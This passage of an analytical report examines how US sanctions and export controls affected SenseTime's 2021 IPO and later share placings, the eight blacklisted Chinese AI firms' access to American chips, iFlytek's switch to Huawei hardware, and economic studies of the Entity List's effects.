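SenseTime missed its pricing date, and on 13 December it postponed the listing and promised to refund applicants. SenseTime's *Expected Publication of Supplemental Prospectus and Postponement of the Listing* (2021) tied the postponement directly to the Treasury's action. The postponement is the best-documented effect of any US measure on the eight companies' fundraising, and it resulted from the Treasury ban, not the Entity List. SenseTime reopened the sale a week later and began trading on 30 December, 13 days behind schedule.

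The ban changed who bought the shares more than how much SenseTime raised. Before the ban, nine cornerstone investors, who commit to buying a fixed amount before a sale opens to others, had promised $450 million, or about 60 percent of the offering, according to Yicai Global. The relaunched sale had no overseas cornerstones, as Wei (2021), in *SenseTime Revives Hong Kong IPO, Sheds Overseas Cornerstone Investors*, reports. It again had nine cornerstones, but they now promised $511.6 million:

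| Cornerstone investor | Commitment ($ million) |
| --- | --- |
| Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund | 200.0 |
| Xuhui Capital | 150.0 |
| Guosheng Overseas | 72.5 |
| Guotai Junan Investments | 38.0 |
| SAIC (carmaker) | 30.0 |
| Shanghai AI Fund | 6.0 |
| Taizhou Culture & Tourism | 5.1 |
| HKSTP Venture Fund | 5.0 |
| C-MER | 5.0 |

The first two bought 47 percent of the shares on offer. The Mixed-Ownership Reform Fund is state-backed, and Xuhui is the Shanghai district where SenseTime has its head office. The reform fund, Guosheng and the Shanghai AI Fund had signed up before the ban, so the sale already relied heavily on state-linked investors. The ban increased that reliance.

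According to the *Announcement of Offer Price and Allotment Results*, cornerstone investors bought 68.89 percent of the offering. Retail investors applied for 5.18 times the shares initially set aside for them. Institutions applied for only about 1.5 times the shares available in their much larger portion, which is not much given that cornerstone investors had committed to buy three-quarters of that portion.

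SenseTime priced its shares at HK$3.85, the bottom of a range that was the same before and after the ban. Because the range did not change, the gap between its top and bottom, HK$0.14 a share, is a rough ceiling on how much the ban lowered the price. On 1.5 billion shares, that comes to HK$210 million (about $27 million). SenseTime still raised $740 million before costs. The calculation leaves out any earlier effect of the Entity List on the size of the sale, which had already shrunk from the reported $2 billion. It also does not show what investors would have paid without the state-backed buyers.

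Murdoch and Wu (2021) report that the shares closed their first day up 7.3 percent, at HK$4.13, while Hong Kong's Hang Seng Index rose 0.11 percent. The IPO valued the company at $16.4 billion, more than twice its valuation when BIS listed its Beijing subsidiary. An analyst told them that the market had already taken the sanctions into account and that the low price had left room for the shares to rise. The first day's trading is weak evidence of what investors in general thought, because cornerstone investors held so many of the shares and had agreed not to sell for a time.

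### SenseTime's later share sales

SenseTime has since used placings, in which a listed company sells new shares to selected investors, to raise more than twice as much as it did in the IPO. SenseTime's *Completion of Placing of New Class B Shares Under General Mandate* (2024) covers the first placing in the table below, and its *Placing of New Class B Shares Under General Mandate* (2025) gives the terms of the next three. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm that advised HSBC on the latest placing, confirms that it was completed.

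| Completed | New shares (billion) | Price (HK$) | Raised before costs (HK$ billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2021 (IPO) | 1.50 | 3.85 | 5.78 |
| June 2024 | 1.67 | 1.20 | 2.01 |
| December 2024 | 1.87 | 1.50 | 2.80 |
| July 2025 | 1.67 | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| December 2025 | 1.75 | 1.80 | 3.15 |
| April 2026 | 1.70 | 1.91 | 3.25 |

The five placings raised about HK$13.7 billion. SenseTime's *翌日披露报表* (2026), a routine exchange filing, lists about 42.3 billion shares in November 2026, too few for the company to have made another sale of this size after April.

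In June 2024 SenseTime sold shares at 69 percent below the IPO price, and the 2026 price was still only half the IPO price. Existing shareholders therefore gave up a larger part of the company for each dollar raised than they had in the IPO. US restrictions may have contributed to the lower prices, but so may the company's losses, and the sale prices alone cannot be used to separate the two effects.

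SenseTime relaxed its caution about American investors in the June 2024 placing, which it opened to large US institutions under Rule 144A. That rule allows sales of unregistered shares to such buyers. SenseTime did not name the buyers, so it is unclear whether any American institution took part. In December 2025 it again offered shares only outside the United States.

### Companies that already had traded shares

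Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek and Meiya Pico already traded in Shenzhen when BIS added them to the Entity List, so they did not need an exchange's approval to go public. For some of them, the Treasury's investment ban mattered more than it did for SenseTime. On 16 December 2021, six days after naming SenseTime Group Limited, the Treasury extended the ban to eight more companies, including Meiya Pico, Megvii, Yitu and CloudWalk (U.S. Treasury, *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms*, 2021). Hikvision was already under the ban.

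Americans could own shares in Meiya Pico and Hikvision, so the Treasury's ban affected investors immediately. Existing American holders could no longer buy more shares, and they could sell for only 365 days after the designation. An American fund that sold Meiya Pico shares in 2022 was therefore probably responding to the Treasury's ban rather than to the Entity List.

### CloudWalk as a comparison

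CloudWalk is the closest comparison for Megvii and Yitu. It also makes face-recognition software, but BIS did not add it to the Entity List until 2020. It came under the Treasury ban in December 2021, while preparing to list on the STAR Market, and went public there in 2022.

A Chinese face-recognition company could therefore go public in Shanghai while under both US measures. This makes it hard to blame the Entity List alone for Yitu's withdrawal or for Megvii's long wait in Shanghai. CloudWalk might still have raised more without the measures, and its listing is weak evidence about Hong Kong, where companies depend more on international banks and foreign buyers.

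### Losses, government customers and Chinese regulators

Investors also had reasons to hesitate that were unrelated to the blacklist. SenseTime lost 12.2 billion yuan in 2020 and 3.71 billion yuan in the first half of 2021, according to The Standard. It reported its first profit, of 620 million yuan, in the first half of 2026, but still had a loss of 390 million yuan on its own adjusted measure (SenseTime, 2026). Losses are probably the strongest alternative explanation for the weak share price. They are also consistent with the lower target valuation in 2020, which AVCJ links to doubts about the business rather than to the blacklist.

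The effect of depending on government customers is harder to separate from that of the US measures. SenseTime's Smart City division, which sells systems for monitoring public places, brought in 47.6 percent of the company's revenue in the first half of 2021. Paul Triolo, then at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told Fortune that finding profits and growth "beyond government and security-related applications" remained a fundamental challenge for Chinese AI companies. An investor might avoid such a company because city governments are its main customers, or because such work attracts sanctions.

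In November 2021 China's internet regulator added some uncertainty by proposing extra cybersecurity checks for companies that wanted to list in Hong Kong and might affect national security. SenseTime named the proposal as a risk in its draft prospectus, according to the business technology site Verdict. The proposal may have put off some buyers, but SenseTime still listed in December. The only interruption on record followed the Treasury's announcement.

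## Access to US chips and the effect on business

The eight companies bought different things from American suppliers. SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu train their face-recognition models on graphics processors, which do many calculations at once and come mainly from Nvidia. Hikvision and Dahua need smaller chips that process video inside the camera, a speciality of the American company Ambarella. Their recorders also need hard drives, another market that American companies dominate. Face-recognition servers commonly run on chips from Intel, Qualcomm or Nvidia. *‘Apocalyptic’*, an autumn 2019 analysis by The China Project, judged that almost all eight companies needed AI chips from American firms.

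### Stockpiles and continued sales

Hikvision said it relied little on US products and had been preparing for a ban for more than a year, according to Elegant's *The Trump Administration Blacklisted Chinese A.I. Startups* (2019). iFlytek said it had contingency plans, and its chief executive told staff, "We will not be strangled." Both companies had an interest in reassuring investors the week of the listing.

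In 2020 a SenseTime board member, Xu Bing, told Hawkins that the company had "a sufficient level of hardware reserve". SenseTime would not say how long the reserve would last. A stockpile also loses value quickly in this business because competitors can buy newer, faster processors.

Some sales probably continued lawfully. Nvidia and Qualcomm design their chips but pay contractors such as Taiwan's TSMC to make them, and under the 25 percent rule a foreign-made chip could fall outside the EAR. American suppliers had already used this approach with Huawei. Doug Fuller, a China technology scholar, called the threshold a "very large loophole", and Mark Li, a semiconductor analyst at Bernstein Research, said suppliers were finding ways partly around the ban. Paul Triolo of Eurasia Group believed some companies on the list also bought American chips through intermediaries.

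None of these analysts gave sales figures, so the size of this trade is unknown. Hawkins wrote that Nvidia, Qualcomm and Intel could lose billions of dollars if the US strictly enforced the restrictions. Nvidia and Qualcomm declined Hawkins's request for comment. In 2023, more than three years after the listing, The China Project reported that Hikvision was still selling cameras with Nvidia chips, though Hikvision may have bought the chips earlier.

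### The "apocalyptic" forecast

The China Project quoted an unnamed Chinese AI executive who called the listing's effects "apocalyptic." The article focused less on chips than on partners, funding and staff. It reported that American companies had become wary of working with Chinese AI start-ups, that investors had become less willing to fund them, and that skilled staff were leaving or preparing to leave. It described the listing as a "scarlet letter" and suggested that reputational damage to the companies could be its largest effect.

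In *China's AI unicorns overcame US tech ban but face bigger challenge*, Feng and Xue (2020) found that supplies had been disrupted less than people first feared. The bigger problem for SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu was their dependence on government orders for surveillance, which made up 53.8 percent of China's AI applications in 2019. The market had become saturated, and new competitors were entering it. A Megvii investor said that the industry knew about this problem before the listing, but that the technology conflict with the US had pushed companies to act on it.

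These reports do not fully refute the forecast, because they mostly concern supplies. The funding forecast was poor in SenseTime's case, since the company raised money at a higher valuation a year later. The forecast about partners and staff is harder to check, because neither company's accounts would show an American hospital that chose another supplier or an engineer who turned down a job at Megvii.

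### SenseTime's revenue and its prospectus

Hawkins puts SenseTime's 2019 revenue at about $750 million, citing PitchBook, a company that collects data on private firms. The accounts SenseTime published when it went public show 3.03 billion yuan, or roughly $440 million at the 2019 exchange rate. The accounts are the better source, because PitchBook had to estimate the revenue of a private company. Neither figure is much use for judging the listing's effect, because the listing was in force for less than three months of 2019.

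SenseTime said in its 2021 prospectus that the listing had had no material adverse impact, and this statement covers a longer period. It deserves some weight because a company can face legal action for misleading investors in a prospectus. But SenseTime also believed that the restrictions applied only to its Beijing subsidiary. Although that subsidiary owned 68 of the group's 100 material patents, another subsidiary could buy the processors. The group may therefore have avoided harm because the listing did not cover most of it, rather than because it could do without American chips.

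### MIT's research ties

The listing also raised questions about SenseTime's ties to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where its co-founder Tang Xiao'ou had earned his doctorate. In 2018 SenseTime joined MIT's "Quest for Intelligence", a programme of AI research. Hawkins reports that the alliance funded 27 projects involving about 50 faculty members. MIT disclosed three donations in 2018, totalling $8.5 million, from a Hong Kong foundation through which SenseTime donated. A person familiar with the matter estimated a further gift in 2019 at between $1 million and $4 million.

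After the listing, MIT said it would review its relationship with SenseTime but would not return the money. Richard Lester, MIT's associate provost, said that MIT faculty had chosen the projects, the results would be open to publication, and MIT owned all the intellectual property. The October 2019 rule did not stop MIT from accepting a gift or SenseTime from reading the published results. MIT was responding more to the effect on SenseTime's reputation than to the listing's legal force.

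### The October 2022 chip controls

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed most of the route to foreign-made chips. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to send chips above a set performance level, or computers containing them, to any buyer in China. It also applied the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) to such chips when a foreign factory made them with specified US technology, software or equipment. Nearly all makers of advanced chips depend on American design software and machinery, so the percentage of US content no longer determined whether the EAR applied to these chips.

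BIS set a stricter rule for 28 organisations already on the Entity List, requiring licences for less powerful foreign-made chips as well if the makers had used the specified US technology. Most of these organisations were supercomputing centres, universities and chip designers. Only five were also among the 28 that BIS listed in October 2019: Beijing SenseTime, Dahua, iFlytek, Megvii and Yitu. The rule did not cover Hikvision, Meiya Pico or Yixin.

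The table shows how the rule changed the treatment of foreign-made chips with controlled US content at or below the 25 percent threshold.

| Chip made with the specified US technology | Buyer | Licence before October 2022? | Licence after? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advanced AI chip | Megvii | Usually not | Yes |
| Advanced AI chip | Unlisted SenseTime subsidiary | Usually not | Yes |
| Less powerful chip | Megvii | Usually not | Yes |
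| Less powerful chip | Hikvision | Usually not | Usually not |

BIS linked 16 of the 28 organisations to supercomputing or military work but gave no specific reason for including the five companies. It did list AI surveillance as one of the uses of advanced computing that concerned it.

The 2022 rule makes the effect of the 2019 listing much harder to isolate. In 2023, Chinese companies that BIS had never listed were, like SenseTime, unable to buy Nvidia's best processors. The 2019 listing still mattered for the five companies because BIS attached the stricter rule to their existing entries.

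### iFlytek's switch to Huawei chips

iFlytek provides the clearest example of a listed company replacing American chips. In October 2023 it launched a computing platform with Huawei, and in January 2024 it released SparkDesk V3.5, which it called the first foundation model trained on a domestic platform (TechNode's *iFlytek claims the latest version of its AI model is as powerful* (2024)). By April 2025 the company was saying that it trained its large language models entirely on Huawei's computing systems. It presented this as a commercial advantage after Washington moved to restrict exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, according to The Star's *No need for Nvidia* (2025).

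iFlytek was still training models on Huawei chips in 2026. XHToken's *Spark-X2.5-4B*, the technical description of a small model from iFlytek's Spark team, reports that the model was trained on clusters of Huawei's Ascend chips, using about 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text). In the team's own tests, the model scored 90.7 on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, against 88.2 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which is more than twice its size. It scored 67.4 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, against 77.2 for the Alibaba model. Huawei's chips can therefore train a competitive small model, but these scores do not show whether the training cost more than it would have on Nvidia's chips, or by how much.

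In 2019 Pascale Fung, an AI researcher at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, told Elegant that the listing would speed up Chinese firms' work on their own chips. iFlytek's switch fits that prediction, but it came four years after the listing and only one year after the October 2022 controls, which are probably the main reason for its timing.

### SenseTime's chips and recent results

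SenseTime has also moved towards Chinese chips, but has published less about its progress. SenseTime (2026) reports making mainstream Chinese chips up to 2.5 times as efficient as the manufacturers' baseline, measured by the share of a chip's theoretical computing power that a model uses. The company is also working with Hong Kong Science Park on a centre for domestic AI computing, with a target of 40,000 petaflops (quadrillions of calculations a second) by 2030. Neither fact shows what share of SenseTime's current computing runs on Chinese chips.

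SenseTime's revenue rose 36 percent to 2.4 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to SenseTime (2025), and another 23.4 percent to 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2026. The Standard's *China’s SenseTime posts first profit of 617 million yuan since listing* attributes the profit partly to gains on the company's stakes in other AI companies.

SenseTime's business has also changed. In the first half of 2026, generative AI brought in nearly 80 percent of revenue, and computer vision, which includes face recognition, only about 17 percent. The company's growth is therefore poor evidence that the listing left its original computer vision business unharmed. These figures don't clearly show harm either, because computer vision revenue still rose 13.9 percent.

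### Separate US bans on Hikvision and Dahua

Other US measures restrict Hikvision's and Dahua's sales more directly than the Entity List does. A 2018 defence law has barred federal agencies from buying the two companies' video surveillance equipment since August 2019, two months before the listing. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve many electronic devices before they go on sale in the US, stopped approving new video equipment from either company. Approvals could resume only once the commission had accepted the companies' plans to keep the equipment out of sensitive uses.

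The Entity List could raise the two companies' costs, make their cameras worse or put off customers, but it does not restrict their sales. A fall in either company's American revenue would therefore more likely come from the other two bans.

### What the statistical studies measured

Several economists have tried to estimate the effect of the Entity List across many Chinese firms. Most use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in listed firms with the change in similar unlisted firms over the same period. If a listed firm's revenue rises from 100 million to 110 million yuan while a similar unlisted firm's rises from 100 million to 140 million, the estimated effect of the listing is minus 30 million yuan, even though the listed firm grew. The estimate is right only if the two firms would have grown at the same pace without the listing.

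Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa of MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, studied company finances in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (2026). *Technological Decoupling?* (2024), a World Bank paper by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, looked at patents. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) and *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* (Zhang, Lee and Lou, 2025) both studied companies whose shares trade in Shanghai or Shenzhen.

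| Study | Entity List firms in the sample | Years | Estimated effect of listing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149, publicly traded and private | 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, employment down 33%, assets down 36%, no clear change in solvency |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 found in patent records | 2006–2021 | Patents down 9.9%, or 14.0% after adjusting for quality |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Publicly traded manufacturing and IT firms | 2015–2022 | Research spending unchanged, assets down about 6%, subsidies up about 23% |
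| Zhang and colleagues | Publicly traded firms | 2017–2022 | Patent applications and research spending up |

The results on revenue and research can both be true, because a company can lose sales and still file more patents, especially if the state pays for some of the research. Hayakawa and Yang found that the rise in subsidies was concentrated among firms under a presumption of denial, the policy that applies to the eight companies.

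The disagreement over research is harder to explain, but it may arise partly because economists measure research spending as a share of assets. Suppose a firm spends 10 million yuan on research and has assets of 100 million. If its assets fall by 6 percent and its spending stays the same, the ratio rises from 10 to 10.6 percent. Hayakawa and Yang argue that this could account for earlier findings of higher research intensity. However, their estimate of the fall in assets was not statistically significant when they used a second method, and this effect cannot explain a rise in the number of patents.

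The choice of comparison firms also matters. Hikvision had been preparing for over a year, although Zhang and colleagues treat listing as a shock that firms could hardly predict. Hayakawa and Yang found that BIS tends to choose productive firms with large subsidies, which may have been on course to file more patents anyway. Cao and colleagues try to address this by matching each listed firm with an unlisted one that has a similar patent history, which makes their comparison more convincing.

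They also found that the fall in patents came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Listed firms without such partners filed more patents, if anything, so a sample with few American partnerships could show a rise instead of a fall. The most innovative firms in each industry suffered less. Liu and Wen (2025), in *Does U.S. Entity List impel Chinese AI enterprises to exploratory innovation?*, found a similar divide among 168 listed AI firms. Strong ties to Chinese universities were associated with more exploratory research, and reliance on Western patents with less. Because they compared listed firms only with each other, their results cannot show the effect of the listing itself.

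### Applying the averages to the eight companies

The averages are a poor guide to what happened to these eight companies. Only Hikvision, Dahua, iFlytek and Meiya Pico have shares traded in mainland China, so the studies of publicly traded firms can include at most half the group. The patent study covers all types of company, but its data end in 2021, about two years after the October 2019 listing.

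The MITRE study has the longest follow-up, but the typical firm in its sample is small. Average revenue before listing was about 700 million yuan, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely firms vary) of 534 million. SenseTime's 2019 revenue was more than four standard deviations above that average, and Hikvision is far larger than SenseTime. The sample also leaves out firms with less than three years of data after their listing. Some of those firms may have gone bankrupt, in which case the study understates the harm.

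Albertson and colleagues also found that revenue losses grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth. For companies listed in October 2019, the later years include the October 2022 chip controls and, for several of the eight, the Treasury investment ban. The study does not separate their effects from those of the Entity List.

If the 82 percent figure applied to SenseTime, its revenue in the first half of 2025 would have been about 13 billion yuan without the listing, instead of 2.4 billion. That is very hard to believe, because its revenue for all of 2019 was 3.03 billion yuan.
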